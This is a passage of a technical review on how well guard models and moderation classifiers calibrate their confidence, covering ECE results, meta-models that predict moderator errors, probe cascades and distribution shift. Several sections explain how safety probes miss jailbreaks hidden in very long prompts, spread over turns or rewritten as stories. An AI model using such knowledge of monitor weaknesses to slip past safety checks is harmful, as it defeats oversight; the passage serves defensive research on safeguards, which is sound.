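*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of guard-model confidence. It tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks, using the token formula above. The best average ECE was 0.144 for classifying prompts (WildGuard) and 0.114 for classifying responses (MD-Judge). Several guards gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 0.9, whether or not the verdicts were right.

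Calibration was often worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. WildGuard had an ECE of 0.349 on these prompts, even though its F1 was 0.928. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items that get flagged.

If the F1 of 0.928 and the ECE of 0.349 describe the same verdicts, at least 0.21 of the ECE must come from correct verdicts given too little confidence. That F1 is possible only if at most about 13% of verdicts are wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the error rate. In a review queue, the underconfident correct verdicts would take places that should go to wrong ones.

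The reliability of confidence scores also depended on which model wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 0.092 on replies by Qwen to 0.373 on replies by Koala, an older chatbot. Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on one model's replies do not generalise well. But WildGuard was trained on replies from several models and still had this problem.

#### Two repairs

Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one benchmark, XSTest, and used it on all the others. For the first Llama Guard, ECE on XSTest fell from 0.205 to 0.094, but the average over seven prompt benchmarks fell only from 0.285 to 0.263. Hu fitted each model's temperature on half of a mixed pool of items, and ECE on the other half fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The two studies also used different models, but much of the difference in improvement probably comes from how closely the fitting data matched the test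 data.

The corrections in Hu's experiment were large. The temperature that suited Llama-3.1-8B was 9, which lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.62. When there are only two labels, this correction doesn't change the order in which decisions are reviewed.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The system gives the guard model an empty input, such as a single space, and records the probability of each label. For each real item, it then divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the empty input, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Llama Guard 3 gives a space a 0.905 probability of being safe and a 0.095 probability of being unsafe. If a comment has a 0.30 probability of being unsafe, dividing gives 0.30 / 0.095 = 3.16 for "unsafe" and 0.70 / 0.905 = 0.77 for "safe", and rescaling gives a probability of 0.80 for "unsafe".

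So both the comment's verdict and the review queue change, because the comments with scores nearest to 0.5 are now those that used to score near 0.095.

On prompts, contextual calibration lowered average ECE for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241. When the input is a single space, WildGuard gives it a 0.995 probability of being safe, so after the correction it flags anything that originally had more than a 0.005 probability of being unsafe. On responses, the method made calibration worse for seven of nine guards.

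#### Newer guards

Newer guards are not consistently better than those of 2024 at detecting unsafe text or at giving reliable confidence scores. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. The table shows averages for five of them. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), so it penalises confident errors heavily.

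| Guard | AUPRC for unsafe text | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard (2024) | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 0.841 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (2025) | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard (2026) | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.33 |

A classifier that gave every item a probability of 0.5 would have a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.69. Llama Guard 4's NLL is more than twice that, so it must make some errors with high confidence, and a review queue that selects the most uncertain decisions would miss them.

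LLaDA-Guard predicts parts of a text from a label, the reverse of the usual approach. It hides 15% of the tokens and measures how well it can fill them in, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Its score is the difference between the hidden tokens' log-probabilities under the two assumptions. By default it repeats this with three sets of hidden tokens, so each item takes six passes. Lek and colleagues measured calibration and the detection of unsafe text, but did not test whether the score would put errors at the front of a review queue.

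They also found, as Liu and colleagues had in 2024, that some guards asked to judge a response judge the prompt instead. They attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard flagged the response 42 percentage points more often with the unsafe prompt, and LLaDA-Guard flagged it 6 points more often. The increase was below 1 point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses. A guard with this weakness may flag a polite refusal because the request was unsafe.

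Guards also have narrower policies than general-purpose models. In Hu's comparison, four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model and were better calibrated on average. But ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed 50% of the harmful items.

### Training a second model to predict the moderator's mistakes

The scores above can be combined. Bachar and colleagues, whose cost ratio came up with Chow's rule, trained a meta-model to estimate whether a language model's moderation decision is right. It works in five steps:

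1. The moderator answers with one of four codes: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 for "inconclusive evidence" and 3 for "inconclusive definition". Code 2 is for items with missing or unclear content, such as a video without its transcript. Code 3 is for cases that the policy does not settle.
2. The system computes features from the probabilities of the possible answers, including MSP, entropy and the gap between the top two. It does this once for the five likeliest tokens of any kind and once for the four valid codes.
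3. It adds the moderator's stated confidence, both as a number and as one of five bands, and records whether the answer was code 2 or code 3.
4. A ridge regression turns the features into an estimate, s, of the probability that the decision is right.
5. The system accepts the decision if s is at or above a threshold and otherwise sends the item to a person.

Ridge regression chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

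average of (z − w · f − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where f is the list of features and z is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, features that nearly repeat each other, as entropy and MSP do, could get large weights of opposite sign that fit accidents in the training data. A further calibration step turns the output into a probability.

The threshold is the value between 0.35 and 0.70 with the lowest cost on held-out data, and it was usually near 0.5. If the probabilities were accurate, the cost formula would give a threshold of 0.68. The threshold was probably lower because Bachar and colleagues removed many correct decisions from the training data. A model trained on such data will overstate the chance of error on ordinary traffic.

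Bachar and colleagues would also send items with code 2 to senior reviewers and use items with code 3 to prompt changes to the policy.

#### Results

The two datasets are 1,680 English texts from OpenAI's moderation benchmark and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The table compares the meta-model with the best of three single scores: MSP, margin and entropy. AUROC measures how well each method detects the moderator's errors, and the costs are for the whole test set.

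| Moderator and data | AUROC, single score → meta-model | Cost, no review | Cost, single score | Cost, meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, text | 0.836 → 0.935 | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| GPT-4o, text | 0.905 → 0.906 | $127 | $74 | $51 |
| GPT-4o mini, video | 0.840 → 0.887 | $42 | $37 | $22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, video | 0.752 → 0.683 | $42 | $51 | $40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, video | 0.674 → 0.694 | $42 | $80 | $45 |

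Better ranking explains only some of the savings. For GPT-4o on text, the meta-model had the same AUROC as entropy but sent 151 items to people, compared with 275 for entropy. That saving probably comes from a better threshold. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on video, the meta-model ranked errors worse than a single score but cost less because it sent so few items for review. In the last row, reviewing nothing would have had the lowest cost.

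The strongest result is in the first row, where the meta-model found nearly as many errors as the margin but sent people fewer than half as many items. The reported F1 scores imply that the meta-model sent 148 items, about 105 of them errors (a review efficiency of 0.71), and the margin sent 331, about 117 of them errors (0.35).

The dollar figures overstate the benefit because the cost formula counts each avoided loss twice. If it counted each loss once, at the stated cost ratio, the first row would come to about $127 with no review, $207 with the margin and $118 with the meta-model. The saving from the meta-model is small because a review costs 64% as much as an error, and it would grow if reviews were cheaper.

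All three groups of features helped. Removing the probability features usually raised costs the most, and removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%.

Bachar and colleagues also asked the moderator to write out its reasoning in three steps before answering. This inflated its confidence and worsened its calibration, so they left the reasoning out of their main results. The finding may not apply to models trained to reason. Hu tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to reason from a stronger model's answers. Its ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version, and its area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.121, compared with 0.300.

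### What happens to the meta-model on new data

Bachar and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test items, so they always tested the meta-model on the same kind of data they had trained it on. They discuss generalisation by comparing results on the two datasets, but they trained a separate meta-model for each and did not test a meta-model trained on one dataset on the other.

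The meta-model can miss confident errors, just as the single scores do. If the moderator is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar insult, every feature looks as it would for a correct decision, so no choice of weights would reveal the error.

In the closest test, *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) at Microsoft trained models to predict whether a guard's verdict is correct, using the text and the verdict but no confidence score from the guard. They tested on each of 13 safety datasets in turn, after training on the other 12. The results below are for their predictor based on Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters.

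| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Error-detection AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 0.69 | 0.781 | 0.206 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.58 | 0.766 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.68 | 0.732 | 0.216 |

The ranking was still useful on unfamiliar datasets, but the probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average. A cost-based threshold like the one Bachar and colleagues use relies on those probabilities, so these errors would affect it more than a queue that sends a fixed number of items to people. Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading the probabilities as estimates of accuracy.

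Even the ranking may partly reflect a simple pattern in the guards' errors. The guards missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs but wrongly flagged only 6% to 10% of harmless ones, so a predictor could do fairly well by treating every "safe" verdict as suspect. The ranking was also far too weak to keep the amount of review low. Even the best predictors could leave only 24% to 36% of decisions automatic while keeping selective risk at 10%.

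A stronger model did better without any training. Given ten examples from the other datasets, GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether Granite Guardian's verdicts were right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for trusting every verdict. But checking a verdict requires judging the text itself, so a platform that can afford to check verdicts with GPT-5.4 might do as well to use it as the moderator. GPT-5.4 also returned only "correct" or "incorrect", which does not rank items within either group.

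### Probes on long and unfamiliar conversations

Probes take so little compute that developers can run them on every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed probes that now run in Gemini products.

They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, in which the request sits before, after or between large amounts of code. They also tested conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and attacks that another model rewrote as stories. The table gives the percentage of attacks missed and, in the last column, the percentage of long harmless prompts wrongly flagged.

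| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Rewritten attacks | Long harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Maximum over tokens (20 heads) | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 38.5 | 82.1 |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

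Averaging explains the first row. Suppose each harmless token scores −1, each token of an attack scores +10, and the probe flags a prompt whose average is above zero. A 500-token prompt containing a 100-token attack averages +1.2, so the probe flags it. A 100,000-token prompt containing the same attack averages −0.99, almost the same as a harmless prompt's −1. The probe misses the attack, and does so with high confidence because the score is far from the threshold.

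An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but in a very long prompt the harmless tokens can still outweigh those of the attack. Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this but can cause false alarms, because any one of the harmless tokens in a 900,000-token prompt may score high. The rolling-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, which nearly solved both problems.

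That design fixed the problem with longer prompts, but not the problems with other shifts. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of rewritten ones, both about twice the rate for prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, and the probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but Kramár and colleagues put the cost at 22 times that of training on short prompts.

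These probes predict harm, but a probe that predicts the model's own errors may work better under some shifts. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested one on six models that had to track which items in a text belong together. Trained once and then left unchanged, the probe predicted errors better than the models' own confidence did on all six models under each of three shifts, such as new vocabulary, and on five when two shifts were combined. The task is much simpler than moderation, where the probe has not had a comparable test.

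### Cascades

A cascade first runs a classifier that takes little compute and uses more demanding ones only where they are needed. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that applies two thresholds to a probe's score. It allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide and overlapped.

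*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's one-sided cascade for blocking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A small model checks every exchange, and a larger one checks only those that the small model flags. Since a flag at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the system can tolerate many false alarms at that stage. The first stage flagged about 10% of traffic.

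The small model costs about a third as much to run as the large one. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage costs as much as 33 large-model checks and the second stage adds 10, so the first accounts for 77% of the total. The later version uses a cheaper first stage, a linear probe, and costs an eighth as much. It flags 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that worked fully on all eight target questions.

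Human review could be the last stage. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) suggests spending the money that probes save on stronger checks, including human review. Suppose a probe settles 90,000 of the example platform's 100,000 daily items, a language model checks the other 10,000, and moderators read the 2,000 with the language model's lowest confidence scores. If half of the probe's errors are among the 90,000, moderators will never see them, however good the language model is. This could happen with the averaging probe on long conversations, because nearly every attack would score like a harmless prompt and stop at the first stage.

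Google DeepMind and Anthropic measured their cascades' errors, refusals and successful attacks without a human stage, so the results do not show how many errors moderators would find. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* offers a remedy for a weak first stage. Its probes learned from synthetic conversations, and adding labelled samples from the setting where they would be used improved them significantly, in the best case outperforming a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model. To correct the misses that a cascade never sends to its second stage, those samples would have to include conversations that the probe had confidently passed.

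## Why a score stops tracking error when the data change

A platform tests its uncertainty score on comments that people have already labelled, then relies on it for comments that nobody has labelled. The link between score and error can change in between. Write e(s) for the error rate among decisions with uncertainty score s. Two conditions describe what the platform needs:

- **Ranking condition:** on the new data, e(s) still rises with s. A queue that sends the top 2,000 comments to moderators needs only this.
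- **Threshold condition:** at each score level, e(s) is the same on the new data as on the old. A fixed threshold needs this, because the platform chose it for the error rate it marked in testing.

If the score ranked errors well on the old data, the threshold condition guarantees the ranking condition. The reverse is not true, as these invented error rates show:

| Uncertainty score | Error rate in testing | After shift A | After shift B |
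|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| Middle | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| High | 30% | 45% | 30% |

After shift A, moderators who start with the highest scores still read the comments the classifier is most likely to have misjudged, but the comments left to the classifier contain four times as many errors as the platform expects. After shift B, the ranking fails too, because decisions with low scores are wrong more often than those with medium scores.

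Neither condition keeps the workload constant, because more comments can still land in the high levels, as on a busy election night.

### When the mix changes within a score level

Suppose one score level holds two kinds of comment. The classifier is wrong on 5% of the plain insults and on 50% of the coded abuse, which uses innocent-looking words in place of slurs. In the test data, 90% of the comments at this level are plain insults, so the error rate is

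0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.095.

The platform then attracts users from a forum where coded abuse is common, and the mix becomes 40% plain insults and 60% coded abuse:

0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.32.

This is pure covariate shift, because every comment has the same correct label and gets the same classifier output as before. Only the mix of comments has changed, yet the error rate at this score level has more than tripled, from 9.5% to 32%.

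The ranking can fail in the same way. Suppose the next higher score level contains borderline remarks, and the classifier is wrong on 20% of them both before and after the shift. Before the shift, moderators should read the borderline remarks first. After it, 2,000 borderline remarks contain 400 errors, while 2,000 comments from the lower level contain 640, so moderators should read the lower level first.

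In general, e(s) is the average chance of error among items with score s. Covariate shift doesn't change any item's chance of error, but it changes which items go into the average. The average is guaranteed to stay the same only if every item with score s has the same chance of error. Ordinary calibration doesn't ensure this, because it constrains only the average.

Multicalibration is a stricter property that requires confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups as well as overall. Rabanser and Papernot link it to a practical test, training a second model to predict the classifier's errors. If the second model predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, some items with the same score have different chances of error, and the error rate at that score could change when the mix of items changes. By this test, GPT-4o mini's single scores had that weakness in Bachar and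 colleagues' moderation experiment, because the meta-model found errors much better than any of them did.

### A video experiment in which the changes cancelled out

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first saw up to 18 frames from each video, then only 6. Its overall error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%.

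Ortiz then accepted only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.71. With the same threshold, removing the frames reduced coverage from 63.7% to 53.7% but barely changed the error rate among accepted answers, which went from 9.4% to 9.3%.

It did not keep its meaning for each type of question. There were 100 questions of each type, and the reported percentages imply these counts:

| Question type | Answers accepted, 18 → 6 frames | Errors among them |
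|---|---|---|
| Why or how something happened | 57 → 40 | 3 → 1 |
| The order of events | 53 → 40 | 9 → 3 |
| What, who or where | 81 → 81 | 6 → 11 |

For the descriptive questions in the last row, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.4% to 13.6%. The other two types offset this increase. The counts are small, so some of the difference may be chance, but a system that received mostly descriptive questions could not have relied on the old threshold.

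Ortiz is more critical, concluding that confidence does not reflect how much evidence the model has. The model lost about two-thirds of its frames, yet its median stated confidence stayed at 0.9. The average probability it gave to its chosen answer rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876.

For a review queue, though, confidence should follow the chance of being right, which fell by only about four percentage points. Average stated confidence fell by about three. A drop in proportion to the number of frames would have made confidence far too low. Ortiz acknowledges that many of the missing frames may have been redundant. A harder test for moderation would remove information that decides the answer, such as the post that a sarcastic comment replies to.

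### When toxic comments become rarer

Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives the exact correction. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If comments within each label look the same as before, the odds that any particular comment is toxic change by the same factor as the odds for comments overall:

new odds for a comment = old odds for it × (new overall odds / old overall odds).

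If the share of toxic comments falls from 10% to 1%, the overall odds that a comment is toxic fall from 1:9 to 1:99, so every comment's odds should be divided by 11. A comment with a stated probability of 0.50 has odds of 1:1, which should now be 1:11, a probability of about 0.08. A comment whose true probability is now 0.50 would have stated odds of 11:1, a probability of about 0.92.

The table assumes that the stated probabilities were accurate before the shift and that the classifier still removes everything above 0.50. The rows for 0.08 and 0.92 use the unrounded values, 1/12 and 11/12.

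| Stated probability | Decision | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Chance of error before | Chance of error now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | leave up | 0.08 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.20 | leave up | 0.16 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.49 | leave up | 0.25 | 49% | 8% |
| 0.51 | remove | 0.25 | 49% | 91% |
| 0.80 | remove | 0.16 | 20% | 73% |
| 0.92 | remove | 0.08 | 8% | 50% |

A queue centred on 0.5 now wastes much of its capacity. The comments just above 0.5 are worth reviewing because most of them are wrongful removals, but the classifier decides 92% of those just below it correctly. Half of the removals at 0.92 are wrong, yet they have the same uncertainty score as the comments at 0.08, where almost every decision is right.

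Reviewers would work most efficiently by reading every flagged comment with a predicted probability of up to about 0.99 before any comment the classifier left up. This may help explain why ordering by toxicity was sometimes more efficient for Kivlichan and colleagues' news comments, where toxic comments were much rarer than in the training data.

If the platform moves its removal cut-off to 0.92 to match the new odds but leaves the review queue centred on 0.5, moderators will read comments that the classifier correctly leaves up 92% of the time. Comments scored near 0.92, where removal is right about half the time, will be decided automatically.

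Correcting for label shift keeps comments in the same order by toxicity but changes their order by uncertainty. Uncertainty depends on how close a comment's predicted probability of being toxic is to 50%, and the correction puts different comments near that point.

### When the rules or meanings change

Suppose a platform bans a phrase on Monday that it allowed on Sunday. Each day, 500 of its 100,000 comments contain the phrase, and the classifier gives each one a 0.01 probability of being toxic. About five of the 500 decisions are wrong on Sunday, and all 500 are wrong on Monday. Each comment's uncertainty score is 0.0099 on both days, so the comments stay near the back of the review queue.

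A better formula would not help, because any score calculated only from a comment and a fixed classifier is the same on both days. A score that put these comments at the front of the queue on Monday would also have put them there on Sunday, when almost all the decisions were right.

None of the scores covered so far can detect this change. The members of an ensemble all learned the old rule, so they still agree. The comments are familiar, so their feature distances are small. Small changes to the wording affect the output exactly as they did before the rule changed. The distribution of scores is also unchanged, so an alarm for unusual scores won't go off.

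A change in meaning often brings other changes with it. For example, a word that turns into a slur may appear in new threads or next to new hashtags, and a score could reflect those unfamiliar surroundings if they change too. But to detect the change in meaning itself, a platform needs information from outside the comment, such as fresh labels, appeals or the date of a policy change.

Doku expresses the problem as a sum:

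outcome = f(x) + g(x, t) + noise.

Here, f(x) is the stable part and g(x, t) is the part that depends on time or other context. Adding more old data improves the estimate of f but gives little information about how g has changed since those data were collected.

Doku tested abstention on newer film ratings, with confidence based on rating counts. The root mean squared error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 when the system abstained on the least confident 10% of predictions, but rose to 1.035 when it abstained on the least confident 25%. Abstaining at random never changed the error by more than 0.003.

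The figures imply that the predictions removed as the abstention rate rose from 10% to 15% had an error of only about 0.89, so the system was abstaining on some of its best predictions.

Confidence based on the number of ratings for each film worked well for a different problem, predicting ratings by people the system had never seen. Abstaining on 25% of predictions cut the error from 1.057 to 1.012. The number of ratings shows where data are scarce, but it doesn't detect changes in taste.

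On the newer ratings, disagreement among five models worked better than the count and cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001. A score based on how recent the ratings were also lowered the error, to about 1.017, but adding the counts to that score made it worse than no abstention. Re-estimating the thresholds on recent ratings did not help, because the ranking was wrong. Doku notes that this evidence of failure comes mainly from one dataset, and changes in the mix of users and films may also have contributed.

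### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a common type of network almost always becomes more confident on inputs unlike anything in its training data, though one might expect its probabilities to drift towards one half. The network's units, called ReLUs, pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

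The argument has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input, Vx + a.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number t. Beyond some value of t, the scaled input stays in one region, and its logits are t × Vx + a.
3. The gap between the top two logits then grows in proportion to t, unless the two happen to grow at the same rate. As the gap grows, softmax pushes the top probability towards 1.

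If two labels' logits differ by 0.5t, for example, the top probability is 0.92 at t = 5 and 0.99995 at t = 20. MSP uncertainty therefore shrinks as the input gets stranger. The approximate adversarial radius would not help, because the margin grows while its gradient stays the same, which makes the decision look more secure.

The proof relies on inputs that can grow without limit. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when inputs are bounded. Pixels, for example, have a maximum brightness. Comments use a fixed set of tokens, and BERT rescales its internal numbers at every layer, so the theorem doesn't prove that a toxicity classifier will be nearly certain about new slang. It does show that accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee low confidence on strange ones.

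Hein and colleagues reduced the problem on images by also training the network to have low confidence away from the training data, including at the point near each artificial example where its confidence was highest. Test error on the original task stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network. It proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data, and that in ReLU networks the extra class gets a higher probability there than the original classes. A platform could have people review comments assigned to the extra class, although many unfamiliar comments are harmless and the classifier already handles them correctly.

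### Misleading cues and uneven benefits

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about ordinary inputs if it has learned a shortcut. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of chest X-rays. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

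The network can make such errors with high confidence because the absence of a tube pushes its prediction strongly toward healthy. A toxicity classifier could make the same kind of mistake if, for example, nearly all the comments with religious greetings in its training data were harmless.

Jones and colleagues tested five datasets where earlier work had found shortcuts. They split each dataset into groups by correct label and by whether the misleading cue was present, then raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy among the remaining automatic decisions. Average accuracy improved on all five, but the results for the worst group varied:

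- **Hair colour in photographs, with gender as the cue:** accuracy in the worst group fell as the network abstained more.
- **Toxicity in online comments, with mentions of Christianity as the cue:** accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. The classifier was BERT, and the dataset, CivilComments, has 448,000 comments. Bird photographs and chest X-rays gave similarly mixed results.
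- **Whether one sentence follows from another, with negation words as the cue:** as coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The gap between them widened from 12 percentage points to 20.

On each dataset, the worst group did substantially worse under the real classifier than under a reference that made the same numbers of right and wrong automatic decisions but spread them without regard to group. Scores from Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

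This happens because of how confidence is distributed within each group. Jones and colleagues define a signed margin, which for two labels is half the logit margin, with a minus sign if the decision is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the decisions with signed margins closest to zero, whether they are right or wrong. Accuracy then depends on how many decisions remain in each tail.

The next table shows three invented groups whose signed margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The system sends a person every decision with a confidence below 0.88, meaning those with a signed margin between −1 and 1.

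| Group | Average signed margin | Accuracy of all decisions | Accuracy of automatic decisions | Sent to people | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 48% | 86% |
| B | 0.2 | 58% | 65% | 67% | 73% |
| C | −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 62% | 55% |

Abstaining raises accuracy in groups A and B but widens the gap between them. In group C, it lowers the accuracy of the automatic decisions because the confident ones are even more likely to be wrong than the rest. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions with a suitable shape, including the bell curve, abstaining raises accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

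Review still lowers group C's final error rate if the reviewers are right, but it catches only 55% of the group's errors while covering 62% of its decisions. Choosing the same number of decisions at random would catch about 62% of the errors on average.

Shortcuts also make a queue less reliable when the mix of groups changes. If 95% of comments come from group A and 5% from group C, 7% of the automatic decisions are wrong. If each group supplies half of the comments, 37% are wrong, even though nothing has changed within either group.

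Training can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues used group DRO, which uses group labels during training to produce similar accuracy in every group. Abstaining then improved accuracy in all of them. The method requires knowing which groups matter before the data change, and a platform may not have labels for a kind of coded abuse it has not yet noticed.

### Early evidence on calibration under shift

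Much of the later work builds on *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) that covered images, text and online advertising data. For the main image tests, they took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths. They compared ordinary softmax probabilities with temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several Bayesian methods.

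Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions got stronger. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, worked well under mild shifts, but its calibration error rose significantly as the shifts got stronger. Ensembles were the best calibrated under strong shifts, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from their size.

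In a smaller test, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then gave them images that were not digits. Most methods still returned confident predictions, so the problem that Hein and colleagues describe occurred even though the inputs were bounded.

Most of these results concern calibration, so they bear on the threshold condition rather than the ranking. On Kivlichan and colleagues' news comments, an ensemble ranked errors no better than a single BERT.

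### Distance from an ideal queue

Rabanser and Papernot examine ranking more directly by measuring the gap between a classifier's accuracy on its automatic decisions and the accuracy it would have if its score ranked every error as more uncertain than every correct decision. If overall accuracy is a and coverage, the share of decisions made automatically, is c, this ideal accuracy is 1 when c is at most a, and a / c otherwise.

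For the example platform, which decides 98% of comments automatically, the ideal accuracy before the shift is 0.96 / 0.98, or 98.0%. The actual accuracy is 96.7%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points when calculated before rounding. After the shift, the ideal accuracy is 91.8% and the actual accuracy is 90.2%, a gap of 1.6 points.

They attribute the gap to five sources:

- **Label noise:** the correct label is inherently uncertain.
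- **Limits of the model:** the classifier is too simple for the task.
- **Ranking error:** the score puts items in the wrong order.
- **Sampling noise:** the test set is finite.
- **Everything else:** mainly imperfect training and distribution shift.

The five terms work better as a list of things to check than as a calculation. They add up to an upper limit on the gap, so they do not show exactly how much each source contributes. The term for the limits of the model is also flawed. As printed, it compares the probability that the decision is right with the probability that the label is 1, so a correct "not toxic" decision on an obviously harmless comment counts as an error of nearly 1. Because most comments are harmless, the limit would be too loose to be useful on moderation data.

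Rabanser and Papernot tested shifts on artificial two-dimensional data, on CIFAR-10-C (CIFAR-10 images with added corruptions), and on Camelyon17, where a network looks for cancer in tissue images from a hospital not in its training data. The classifier fell further below the ideal as the shift grew stronger. They conclude that abstaining no longer isolates the easy inputs.

But the gap can also widen because there are more errors to rank, so a wider gap does not prove that the ranking got worse. The same is true of E-AURC, which is the gap's average over all coverages. Rabanser and Papernot present the shift results as curves, without numbers for ranking alone, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

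### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Half had learned from satellite or aerial images, and most of the others from everyday photographs. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each one, using four sets of satellite and aerial images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity.

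Nearly all the classifiers became overconfident. Under cloud corruption, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34 at severity 3 and to 0.15 at severity 5. On clean images, abstaining on the least confident 10% of decisions improved accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank to about zero as the corruption became more severe, and for a few encoders abstaining slightly lowered accuracy.

Part of that loss is unavoidable. If only 15% of decisions are right, removing 10% of all decisions raises accuracy to at most 0.15 / 0.90, or 16.7%, so even a perfect score could add only 1.7 percentage points. The ranking has therefore worsened less than the shrinking gain suggests, although the negative gains do mean that, for some encoders, the removed decisions were wrong less often than the ones kept.

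E-AURC is more informative when compared with its value for a random score, which is −a ln(a) at accuracy a. The last two columns are approximate because they use accuracy averaged across encoders and datasets.

| Cloud | Accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC of a random score | Share of the random value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
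| Severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

Confidence became much worse at ranking errors but was still better than random on average, even under the heaviest cloud. At severity 5, cloud covers the whole image, so some images may not show enough to determine the correct label. Classifiers should have low confidence in those cases, but these did not.

Lehmann and colleagues found a possible reason for the confident errors. Corruption changed the features from encoders trained on satellite and aerial images less than those from encoders trained on photographs, but accuracy fell just as much. The classifier computes its confidence from these features, so if they barely change, its confidence is unlikely to fall much.

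For the first group of encoders, 14% of decisions were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9, and came from images whose features had moved more than the median. The share was 6% for the second group. The evidence is correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but the fewest errors of this kind.

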